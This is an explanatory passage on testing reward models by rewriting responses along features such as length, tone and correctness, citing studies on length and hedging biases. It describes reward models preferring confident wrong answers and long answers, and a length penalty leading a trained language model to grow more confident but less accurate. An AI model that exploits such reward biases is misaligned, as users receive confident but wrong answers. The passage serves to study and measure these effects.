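The direct check is to change the features of a response and measure how its score changes. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite responses along 15 named features, including correctness, assertiveness and verbosity. GPT-4o worsened the response that the reward model preferred and improved the other one, and the researchers recorded which changes reversed the model's choice. Whether the choice reverses also depends on how close the two scores were initially, so the change in score is a more precise measure.

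Testing a reward model takes far fewer pairs than testing people, because the model gives every response a number and always gives the same text the same score. To test length, tone and correctness, a designer can write all eight versions of an answer to each question. The effect of length is the average score of the four long versions minus that of the four short ones. The designer can also use the eight scores to calculate how the features interact, and repeat the test on many questions to see whether the effects vary. If annotators choose between pairs of the same texts, the designer can compare the weights the model gives these features with the annotators' weights. Comparing the relative sizes of the weights is safest, since the overall scale of the scores may have drifted in training.

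The test questions should not appear in the training data, and ideally the test responses should come from a different model than the training responses. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, GPT-4o wrote the altered responses for both retraining and testing, using the same instructions. Their results therefore do not show whether the retrained models would react the same way to jargon from another writer.

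Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models in this way. For each school maths problem, they had a correct answer and a wrong answer of similar length, about 170 to 180 words on average, and a correct answer rewritten to be much longer, at 477 words. A model that ignores length should prefer each correct answer to the wrong one equally often. An older model chose the shorter correct answer over the wrong one no more often than chance, but usually chose the long one. Several newer models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have gone too far. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown whether a model favoured long answers or short ones.

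Fein and colleagues also varied tone independently of correctness, by starting some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, and hedging a correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. They argue that hedging should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one. A single weight on tone can't do both, so a reward model has to learn how tone interacts with correctness. The hedged answers were also slightly longer, which may account for a little of the effect.

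A reward model can pass such a test and still give poor results when a language model trains on its scores. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from a reward model's scores and trained a small language model on the result. With the strongest penalty, the model's average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. A length penalty also discourages hedging, because hedging takes extra words.

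Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can rule this out, even if the true reward of every response is known. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test results but different starting language models. Depending on the starting model, the correction works cleanly, works with side effects, shifts the problem to another feature or makes the responses worse. They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n selection or a short training run with at least two language models, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting responses.
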